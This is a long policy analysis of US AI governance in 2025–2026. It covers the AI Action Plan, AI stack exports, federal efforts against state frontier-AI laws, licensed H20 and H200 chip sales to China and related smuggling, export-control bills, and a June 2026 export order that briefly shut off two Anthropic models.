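Unlike the space race, the AI race described in the 2025 AI Action Plan has no defined end point, so by the plan's standard a bigger lead is always better. The plan also says that whoever has the "largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards. On that view, the United States wins by getting other countries to build on its technology, which means selling it to them.

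The plan's first pillar is innovation, which covers deregulation, research, the use of AI in government and the armed forces, and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The second is infrastructure, meaning data centres, electricity and chip factories. The third is diplomacy and security, which covers exports to allies, export controls on adversaries and tests of frontier models.

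None of the plan's recommendations would make a developer delay a model or report a training run. The officials shared the critics' fear about where Biden's 2023 order would lead, writing that it had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". Their one demand of developers concerned content. Federal agencies were to buy language models only from companies that keep them "free from top-down ideological bias".

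### What agencies have done

The table sorts the recommendations that matter most for restraint. Most of the progress column is based on *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit of the plan up to 27 August 2026 by the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank.

| Effect | Recommendation | Progress by late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restrains rivals | Explore location checks on advanced chips | Unclear |
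| Restrains rivals | Watch for countries where sellers divert chips to adversaries | Partial: BIS singled out five countries in November 2026 |
| Restrains rivals | Control the component parts of chipmaking machines | No major change to the equipment controls by August 2026 |
| Restrains rivals | Press allies to match US controls, using tariffs and the foreign direct product rule if they refuse | Partial: 35 countries signed a statement on AI at a US-hosted summit in June 2026, and BIS threatened penalties for tolerating evasion in November |
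| Removes limits at home | Find and repeal federal rules that hinder AI | Begun: the White House asked the public for examples in September 2025 |
| Removes limits at home | Limit AI funding for states with burdensome AI laws | Partial: an order of December 2025 linked grants to a review of state laws |
| Removes limits at home | Reconsider Federal Trade Commission cases that burden AI | Partial: the commission set aside its order against Rytr, an AI writing service, in December 2025 |
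| Removes limits at home | Speed up permits for data centres | Partial: the first projects entered a fast-track process, with no proof yet of shorter waits |
| Adds scrutiny at home | Test frontier models for national security risks | Partial: the government has published several evaluations |
| Adds scrutiny at home | Make federally funded laboratories buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers, and enforce this | Not done by August 2026: a 2024 framework that relies on suppliers' own statements still applied |
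| Adds scrutiny at home | Fund research on interpretability (how models produce their outputs) and on controlling them | Unclear |

The Wilson Center counted 103 recommendations in the plan. Agencies had completed seven, partly carried out 54 and begun work on nine. The auditors could not verify the other 33 from public evidence. Agencies had at least partly carried out 59% of the recommendations, but publishing guidance or opening a programme was often enough to count. Progress was weaker on recommendations that needed construction, money from Congress or another government's agreement.

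The AI Action Plan calls for scrutiny of American AI models but doesn't limit anyone's AI development. It accepts that powerful models might soon help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. It calls for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, to test models "in partnership with frontier AI developers", partly because the dangers of American models are "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries will soon have. It also calls for interpretability research because the armed forces can't easily rely on systems whose behaviour they can't predict. The only new duty among these measures falls on laboratories that take federal research money.

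The evaluations the Wilson Center names are all of Chinese models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Reviews of American models stayed voluntary.

Whitford and Dress (2026) judge in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan* that security policy had moved away from the plan by its first anniversary. By then the administration had restricted foreign access to Anthropic's top models, a kind of control not proposed in the plan.

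### Selling the whole stack

On the day the plan came out, Trump signed Executive Order 14320, which created a programme to export the full American AI "stack" in packages. Each package combines hardware, data systems, models, cybersecurity and applications for fields such as health care and farming, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025). Groups of companies propose packages, and the Commerce Department chooses which to promote. Every package must comply with export controls.

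The White House order *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025) gives its purpose as stronger alliances and "our continued technological dominance". The White House also wanted other countries to depend less on AI from America's adversaries. Taking customers from Chinese suppliers is competition, not restraint, since Chinese companies remain free to sell. Losing customers could still slow them down, because a chipmaker with fewer foreign sales has less to spend on research.

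The programme took more than a year to produce anything for buyers. The department had 78 applications by August 2026 but had not named any priority packages. On 16 November it chose 33 groups, including one led by the software company Salesforce. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) says US commercial diplomats will offer foreign governments the packages from a "menu". ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's name for AI since September 2026.) The chosen groups get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. A second phase, due to open on 30 November, will let companies seek help with a single deal without offering the full stack.

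Selling American chips widely makes it harder to keep them from China. A dealer in Malaysia can ship them on to China, or a Malaysian data centre can rent them to a Chinese company over the internet. BIS has to watch each additional country that buys in bulk. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes reports that one company, Megaspeed, had $12 billion in deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China.

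The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a rule against both practices on the same day that the Commerce Department chose the 33 groups. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the seller knows that the centre will provide a lot of computing power to companies from China or other embargoed countries. The rule exempts computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops. It also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. A government that tolerates evasion could face import restrictions or new licence requirements of its own. The Commerce Department, which includes BIS, could therefore promote American exports to Malaysia while also threatening it with restrictions.

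The rule partly reconciles the two aims by exempting companies headquartered in the United States from the five-country licence if they file certain reports. An American cloud company can then build in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one can, and the chips go abroad but stay under American control. This makes the American offer less attractive to a government that wants control over its own AI. The AI Action Plan had warned that countries would turn to America's rivals if the United States did not meet their demand.

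Some buyers get much better terms. In the same month, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) described an agreement to let Qatar import tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips. At an illustrative $40,000 each, $20 billion would buy 500,000 chips, while Biden's AI Diffusion Rule would normally have capped a country in Qatar's group at the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s over three years.

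Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, worry that the programme will merely approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. If they are right, Washington is giving industry diplomatic support and credit but gaining little extra influence in return. That would fit the lobbying explanation better than the idea that a leading state is strengthening its position.

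### The moratorium and the December order

The AI Action Plan took a fairly moderate line on the states. It called for keeping federal AI money from states with "burdensome" AI regulations, but said Washington should not interfere with states' rights to pass "prudent laws".

Three weeks earlier, the Senate had rejected a much stronger measure. In May 2025 the House had passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senators softened this into a condition on certain federal broadband money, and on 1 July they voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Many Republicans had objected, some to protect state laws on child safety or musicians' voices, and others because they thought Congress should leave the matter to the states. Party therefore doesn't explain the vote. Nor is the vote evidence that senators wanted limits on frontier AI, since the ban would have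 affected many other laws.

Republican leaders were trying again by November (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but they failed to get a ban into the annual defence bill. On 11 December Trump acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws that it considers "unconstitutional, preempted, or otherwise unlawful" (quoted in ExecutiveGov). The order also directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, and linked that review to federal grants. The Justice Department created the task force in January 2026.

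An executive order can't repeal a state law. A valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law (called preemption), but Congress has to pass the federal law or authorize an agency to make it. Without a new federal law, the task force must persuade a court that the state law conflicts with an existing federal statute or violates the Constitution, for example by obstructing trade between states.

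The privacy group EPIC has opposed every federal attempt at preemption since the December order. It argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). This claim is too broad for agencies in general, because Congress sometimes gives them the power to override state law. But Congress has not clearly given any agency that power over AI models.

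### What California and New York require

The best-known state laws on frontier developers are California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it has applied since January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act the week after Trump's December order, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations and place their main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

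| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety plan | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it | Much the same |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours |
| State body | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million for each violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

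SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must publish a report with each new frontier model. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The law protects employees who warn of serious dangers.

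Neither state requires developers to get its approval before training or releasing a model. New York's legislature had passed a version that would have barred developers from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Hochul negotiated the removal of that ban. A developer can therefore comply by publishing an undemanding safety plan and following it.

The two laws still go further than Biden's reporting duty in some ways. They require large developers to publish a safety plan and follow it, and a new governor can't revoke the laws by executive order. But neither gives the government the advance notice of large training runs that Biden's order did.

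### The argument about fifty sets of rules

In the December order, Trump complained that a patchwork of fifty regulatory regimes made compliance harder, particularly for start-ups, and described the United States as in a race with adversaries. A few weeks earlier he had written on social media that China would easily catch up unless America had a single federal standard.

A better version of this argument is that a developer can't sensibly train a separate model for each state, so the strictest large state may set the rule for the whole country. Its legislators answer to their own voters, who may care more about local harms than about the country's lead in AI. If California required a two-month safety review, every developer selling there could lose two months to Chinese competitors, whatever the other 49 states wanted.

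But neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a delay, so the argument must depend on the cost of paperwork. Suppose that each of the fifty states required its own set of reports, and that each set took ten people, each paid $300,000 a year. The total would be $150 million a year, which is 30% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue but 1.5% for one with $10 billion. If the states accepted the same reports, the total would fall to about $3 million a year plus filing costs.

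The second case is closer to what has happened with frontier laws. Hochul had the RAISE Act rewritten to resemble SB 53, and California can let developers meet its incident-reporting duties by complying with equivalent federal rules. The main duties in both states do not apply to start-ups. The complaint about a patchwork is stronger for state laws on how businesses use AI, because those laws can affect much smaller companies and differ more from each other.

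China also regulates its own developers. Since 2023 it has required companies to register chatbots and similar services and to pass a security assessment before offering them to the public. A national requirement like this can burden developers more than several state laws do.

Trump signed the December order three days after he announced that Nvidia could sell H200 chips to China. His officials had separate arguments for those sales, but a government worried mainly about China catching up would be unlikely to oppose safety reporting rules while easing China's access to chips. Both decisions make more sense as help for American companies, though the companies did not all want the same help. Anthropic, for example, had opposed the ten-year moratorium and endorsed SB 53.

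### Congress and the courts in 2026

In March 2026 the administration asked Congress for a national standard that would override some state AI laws. States would keep control over areas such as child protection, zoning and their own purchases of AI. The Wilson Center's summary of the proposal mentions no safety duties for frontier developers, which lends some support to critics who suspected that a single national standard would require very little.

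In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a 269-page draft bill that would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). In exchange, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would have faced audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). SB 53 and the RAISE Act would presumably have been among the first laws suspended, since they regulate development directly.

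House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labour unions and consumer advocates also opposed it. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Yet its regular audits would have restrained American developers more than the reports Biden required. A Republican had helped write the audit requirement, so wanting to stop states from regulating AI doesn't necessarily mean wanting to leave it unregulated.

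Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* reports that Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by late October, and it treats Colorado as the test case in the courts. Colorado passed its law in 2024 to stop AI systems from discriminating in decisions such as hiring and lending, and Trump criticised it in the December order. A ruling on that law might settle little about SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because a duty to prevent discrimination raises different legal questions from a duty to publish a safety plan.

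Despite the federal campaign against state AI laws, California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The state alleged that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026).

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterms and take control in January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks a federal standard is possible. If Congress sends Trump a national standard with binding duties for frontier developers, his objection to fifty sets of rules would not apply. His decision to sign or veto it would show more about his view of US self-restraint than his fight with the states has.

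## The partial return of chip sales to China, 2025–2026

The Trump administration twice allowed sales to China of AI chips that the US government had blocked, first the H20 in July 2025 and then the far more powerful H200 in January 2026. A government that put slowing China first would probably not have done this, so the two decisions are the best evidence against the simple view that the United States always restrains its rivals. But Nvidia's newest chips remained blocked, China itself turned away most of the H200s, and by December 2026 Congress was close to passing its own limits.

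### The H20: blocked in April, released in July

In April 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China, which closed the gap left by the 2023 rule. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and parts it could no longer use. On 13 May BIS announced it would not enforce Biden's AI Diffusion Rule. The same day it warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world could break US export law, because Huawei had probably relied on American technology to make them. Up to this point the administration was easing controls on friendly countries and tightening them on China.

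On 14 July, Nvidia said the government had promised to license the H20 after all. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said on television that he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology, and that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the restriction as a "negotiating chip" in trade talks, where the US wanted China to resume exports of rare-earth magnets. Bessent's explanation fits the prediction that a leading state relaxes a control when it can get something it wants in return, whereas Lutnick's is a theory about how the US can stay ahead.

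In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from the sales to China. The deal was legally awkward, since the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 export control statute forbids fees for licence applications. It also raised almost no money. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chip, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October, of which the government's share would be about $7.5 million.

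### The H200 and the rule of 15 January 2026

Trump met Xi in South Korea at the end of October 2025. He said afterwards that they had discussed Chinese purchases of American chips, but not Nvidia's most advanced generation, Blackwell, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). In November BIS suspended a new rule for a year. The rule had extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by companies on the list.

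On 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the proceeds. The H200's total processing performance (TPP) is almost seven times the H20's. The same day, the Justice Department said it had broken up a network accused of smuggling $160 million worth of H100s and H200s to China.

BIS put the new policy into effect five weeks later. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) did not remove the licence requirement for any chip. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports that meet these conditions:

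- The chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth, the speed at which it can read its own memory, is below 6,500 gigabytes a second.
- The chip was already on sale in the United States when the rule came out.
- The exporter certifies that the sale will not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity away from chips for American users.
- Total shipments of that chip to China and Macau do not exceed 50% of the number shipped to customers for use in the United States.
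- An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States tests the chips there before they leave.
- The buyer screens its own customers and blocks unauthorised remote access. The exporter also has to list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

AMD's MI325X, the company's best chip of the H200's generation, falls just within the performance limits. It performs about 2,615 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 2,615 × 8 = 20,920.

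| Chip | TPP | Share of the TPP limit | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | Share of the bandwidth limit | Eligible for case-by-case review? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 75% | 4,800 | 74% | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,920 | 99.6% | 6,000 | 92% | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 171% | 8,000 | 123% | No |

The H200 would have qualified under a much lower TPP limit, so BIS seems to have set the limit around AMD's chip, much as it set the 2022 limit around the A100.

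The 50% cap can still allow large exports to China. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could ship 500,000 to China. The cap is least likely to limit exports of the older chips that the rule was written to release, because those chips have built up large American sales over years on the market.

Trump imposed the 25% charge separately from the BIS rule, as a tariff on imports. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the easier review covers only exports from the United States. A chip sent straight from Taiwan to Shanghai still faces a presumption of denial. Nvidia therefore has to bring each chip into the United States, where the government collects the tariff and the laboratory does its tests, before sending it on to China. Taxing the chips as imports also avoids an open tax on exports.

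BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centres in other countries. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, could therefore get H200s more easily for a data centre in Beijing than for one in Malaysia, although American officials would probably find the Malaysian one easier to inspect. That's hard to explain if the rule was meant to keep watch over the chips.

### Why Washington loosened the controls

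BIS said the rule would help maintain American "technological superiority" and that its conditions were meant to keep China's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. This is a much less demanding goal than the one Jake Sullivan set in 2022. The H200 is one generation behind Blackwell, so selling it moves US policy back towards staying only a couple of generations ahead, an approach Sullivan had rejected. A leading state could reasonably choose this approach if it cares about being ahead but not much about the size of its lead. The approach is harder to reconcile with the AI Action Plan's goal of dominance.

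Lobbying explains the decision at least as well. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had spent months pressing for the sales, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The US government's clearest gain was the tariff, which would come to about $600 million on the $2.4 billion of chips Nvidia later sold.

The US may also have struck a bargain with China. AsiaOne says Washington and Beijing negotiated the licensing arrangement, and Trump announced it soon after a summit and a trade truce. But the US trade representative said chip controls did not come up when the two presidents met again in Beijing in May 2026 (cited in Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). If the administration had been using H200 licences to win concessions on AI, that meeting would have been a natural time to mention them.

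### What China has received

By September 2026 Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com. Stan puts the limit at 75,000 chips per buyer, while James (2026) puts it at up to 100,000 in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. At the lower figure, ten buyers could have bought 750,000 chips with a combined TPP of about 11.9 billion. That is 15 times what Biden's AI Diffusion Rule would normally have allowed a country such as India or Poland over three years.

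Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026) reports that very few H200 chips had arrived by July, when Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, testified to Congress. In August ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000 each, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). A month later Stan wrote that Chinese customs was still blocking the licensed chips. This was true of bulk shipments, but the August deliveries and Nvidia's accounts show that some chips were reaching China.

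Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At an illustrative price of $30,000 each, that is 80,000 chips. According to AsiaOne, Reuters reported in November that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, and that around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval. The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, because 600,000 chips would cost about $18 billion at the same price. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of them as sold, or the figure is too high.

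On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China. It did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. The company has also told investors to expect no data-centre revenue from China, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s Nvidia comeback tour takes him to a hostile Congress* (2026). After a year in which Washington had been willing to allow sales, China had received perhaps a tenth of the chips it was licensed to buy.

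### The smuggling scandal and the bills in Congress

Huang had resigned over personal misconduct a few days before Nvidia's announcement, and he returned after 11 days when Trump lobbied the board on his behalf. One of the women involved was a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singaporean company that officials suspected of passing Nvidia chips to China. BIS blacklisted Megaspeed in late November. According to The Straits Times, Bloomberg had reported that Blackwell chips, which no one may send to China without permission, had turned up in a Chinese data centre linked to the company.

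House members questioned Huang in private for 11 hours on 1 December. According to *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026), he admitted that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China but said the company had not known. A Republican senator then asked for Commerce Department letters that would show what officials had told Nvidia about the problem. Nvidia denies allowing anyone to evade the controls.

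The administration had already responded with the November rule on remote access and on chip sales to five countries. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to the scandal. Congress is likely to go further. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add three export control bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Supporters needed no further approvals before negotiators could include the bills, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Both houses still have to pass the final text, and Trump has to sign it.

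| Bill | What it would do | Status on 4 December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips | Agreed for the defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Make the Commerce Department require location tracking or stock checks for advanced chips sent abroad | Agreed for the defence bill |
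| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines, after giving allies 150 days to adopt matching controls | Agreed for the defence bill |
| Remote Access Security Act | Extend export control law to the use of controlled chips over the internet | Passed the House in January 2026; the AI Overwatch Act now includes language on the same problem |
| GAIN AI Act | Make chipmakers serve American buyers before they export to China | Dropped from the defence bill in December 2025 |

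The AI Overwatch Act's 18-month ban would cover Blackwell-class chips but would not restore the ban on the H200. BIS already presumes it will deny licences for Blackwell-class chips, and Trump says he doesn't want China to have them. The ban would move that decision from the president to Congress, so Trump could not offer the chips to Xi in a trade deal unless Congress changed the law. The act's 30-day window for Congress to block licences could affect the H200, but how much would depend on the procedure. If it works as it does for arms sales, Congress can block a licence only by passing a resolution that the president can veto.

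The Chip Security Act may be weaker than it looks. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal training, examines the version that a House committee passed in March. The bill gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism and lets it choose among several kinds, including "periodic" audits. A buyer that knows when the auditors are coming can move the chips back in time, so Rehman wants random or short-notice inspections, as in nuclear agreements.

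A year earlier, Nvidia had lobbied successfully against the GAIN AI Act with White House support. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who sponsored the bill, says the company spent $5 million on the campaign. The January rule then adopted part of the bill's idea through its conditions on American supply, which BIS can withdraw at any time. Nvidia seems to have lost on the Blackwell ban, but the equipment maker ASML has had some success in 2026. Negotiators softened the MATCH Act so that companies could service restricted machines in China with US permission.

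Like the Senate's vote on state AI laws, this fight does not divide neatly along party lines. The Star's *How Jensen Huang's Nvidia return could deepen US rift* (2026) reports that analysts expect Huang's return to widen the split between the White House and Congress while strengthening support for controls in both parties. At Huang's public hearing on 3 December, Scott said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut", according to Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, supports all three bills too, but she also wants the US to restrain itself. She said that the country needed to "rein in unlimited development" of AI, and promised to fight for that in the next Congress.

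### The argument over sales

Huang argues that selling chips to China keeps developers there on Nvidia's software. Developers who use Nvidia chips write their programs for CUDA, the company's programming platform, and moving those programs to another company's chips takes time and money. If Washington bans the sales, he argues, Huawei gets a protected home market, with more customers to fund its research and more programmers to find faults in its software, and can later compete with Nvidia abroad. Huang told lawmakers that the United States must not "cede AI infrastructure leadership to China", according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). He accepts that national security requires some limits. He also has an obvious financial interest in the sales, having once valued the Chinese AI market at $50 billion.

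Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the United States should not sell China powerful chips or the machines to make them (EconoTimes, *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*, 2026). On this view, China's AI companies have good engineers and enough money but lack computing power, so selling them chips gives up the main American advantage for a few quarters of revenue. Amodei has a commercial interest too, since Chinese developers compete with Anthropic.

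The effect of selling H200s to China depends largely on whether they replace Chinese chips or add to the total. If Huawei could make more chips but can't find buyers, American sales take business away from it and may slow it down. If Huawei already sells every chip it can make, each H200 increases China's computing power.

The evidence on output favours the view that imports add to the total. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, but did not explain how the government had arrived at the figure. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with Huawei's plans, that the company aimed to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. Huawei's manufacturers cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking machines, and high-bandwidth memory is scarce in China. In December 2025 Chris McGuire of the Council on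 Foreign Relations, an American think tank, combined Huawei's published plans for new chips with estimates of how many it could make. He estimated that its 2026 output would provide only about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's. These forecasts all date from 2025 and would miss any unexpected progress in 2026, but in late November The Straits Times still described Chinese suppliers as being well behind Nvidia.

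The licences were large by this standard. The Ascend 910C has a TPP of roughly 12,500, so 600,000 of them would total 7.5 billion. The 750,000 H200s that Washington was willing to license total 11.9 billion, and adding them would have more than doubled the computing power China got from Huawei's leading chip in 2026. The 80,000 or so that Nvidia appears to have sold total about 1.3 billion. Amodei's side is therefore right that the policy put a good part of the American advantage at risk, although the United States has given up little of it so far.

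Huang's argument has a different problem because it works only if China is willing to depend on American suppliers. Beijing restricted H200 imports to make Chinese companies less reliant on American technology, even though those companies wanted more computing power. Huang can reply that the bans of 2022 to 2025 taught China not to rely on American suppliers, and that steadier sales would have avoided this. That may be true, but the experience with both the H20 and the H200 suggests that China won't accept dependence now.

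### How large the American lead is

The United States has a wide lead over China in computing power. Researchers at Epoch AI catalogued about 500 AI supercomputers from public reports and found that the United States had about 75% of their combined performance in March 2025, and China about 15%. They estimated that the catalogue covered only 10% to 20% of the world's total, and Chinese companies have reasons not to disclose their clusters, so China's true share could be higher. The catalogue also counts machines by location, so China's share excludes computing that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia or Singapore.

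The American lead in models is much narrower. In January 2026 Epoch AI compared when American and Chinese models had first reached the same score on an index that combines many benchmarks. It found that Chinese models had been seven months behind on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. In May 2026 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then among the strongest Chinese models, and estimated that it was about eight months behind. DeepSeek's own estimate was three to six months. All these figures compare released models, so the real gap is larger if American companies hold back stronger systems for longer than Chinese companies do.

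A rough calculation suggests that China makes up for some of its shortage of computing power by other means. The United States had about five times China's computing power in Epoch AI's catalogue. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power used to train leading models grew by a factor of four to five each year up to 2024. If computing power were all that mattered, a developer with a fifth as much would be 12 to 14 months behind, but the measured gap is closer to seven months. This is weak evidence, because a country's total computing power is a poor guide to what any one developer can use, but it is consistent with what DeepSeek has done. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on only 2,048 H800s, the slowed chips that the 2022 rule had failed to cover, and used more efficient methods to make up for the slow links between them.

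It is harder to say whether the controls widened the gap, since nobody can observe what China would have built without them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. This is fairly good evidence that the controls hurt, because he had no reason to flatter American policy. But the gap in models hasn't clearly grown since 2022, so the figures show at most that the controls kept China from catching up faster.

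Smuggling makes the test harder still, because China never faced the controls as written. In June 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024. The estimate was based on reported cases and guesses about how many had gone undetected, and its range ran from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Individual cases suggest that the trade is large. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with illegally diverting $2.5 billion worth of American servers and AI technology to China, according to Sputnik (2026), a Russian state news agency. That is slightly more than Nvidia's total licensed chip sales to China in its best quarter for the H200. Stricter enforcement of the existing rules could therefore affect China's supply about as much as the decision to license the H200 has.

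## The June 2026 export order on Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. The order covered citizens of America's closest allies, at a time when the Trump administration was offering H200 chips to China. Anthropic couldn't tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June. For those 18 days, a law designed to restrain foreigners limited an American developer more severely than anything in Biden's 2023 order had.

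### How an order about foreigners affected Americans

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations, for finding weaknesses in their own software. The government was concerned that people could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use the model's hacking abilities.

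Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the order in an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies immediately, without a published rule or comment period. Commerce has often used such letters to stop chip companies from supplying particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The letter to Anthropic covered foreign nationals everywhere and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times (2026).

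Under export law, Anthropic needed a licence to serve a British engineer in London. Because the order also covered "deemed exports" to foreigners inside the United States, it needed one to serve a British engineer on a work visa in San Francisco, but not an American citizen or permanent resident in Chicago. An online service usually knows where its customers log in and how they pay, but not their nationality. Many customers are companies with foreign staff, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that a company might break the rule even through software that automatically sent its foreign employees' requests to the models.

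Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". A breach carried criminal penalties, so the company had good reason to cut off too many people rather than too few. Its older models stayed available.

### Whether using a model online is an export

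Lutnick's letter cited two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Export regulations also let BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported abilities gave some factual basis for concern about that risk, but it found no precedent for using these powers against all foreigners regardless of country.

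Both powers depend on there being an export (or a later transfer). A Fable 5 user sends a question over the internet and gets an answer, while the model's weights stay on servers that the user never sees. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates three things that Commerce might be controlling:

| What Commerce controls | Fit with existing export rules | Who loses access |
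| --- | --- | --- |
| The weights | Good, since they are the technology itself | Foreign employees who work with the weights, but not ordinary users |
| Dangerous answers | Arguable, since the rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, such as tools for cyberattacks | Foreign users who would receive such answers |
| Any use of the running model | Weak, since BIS has long treated remote use of software as a service and not an export | All foreign users |

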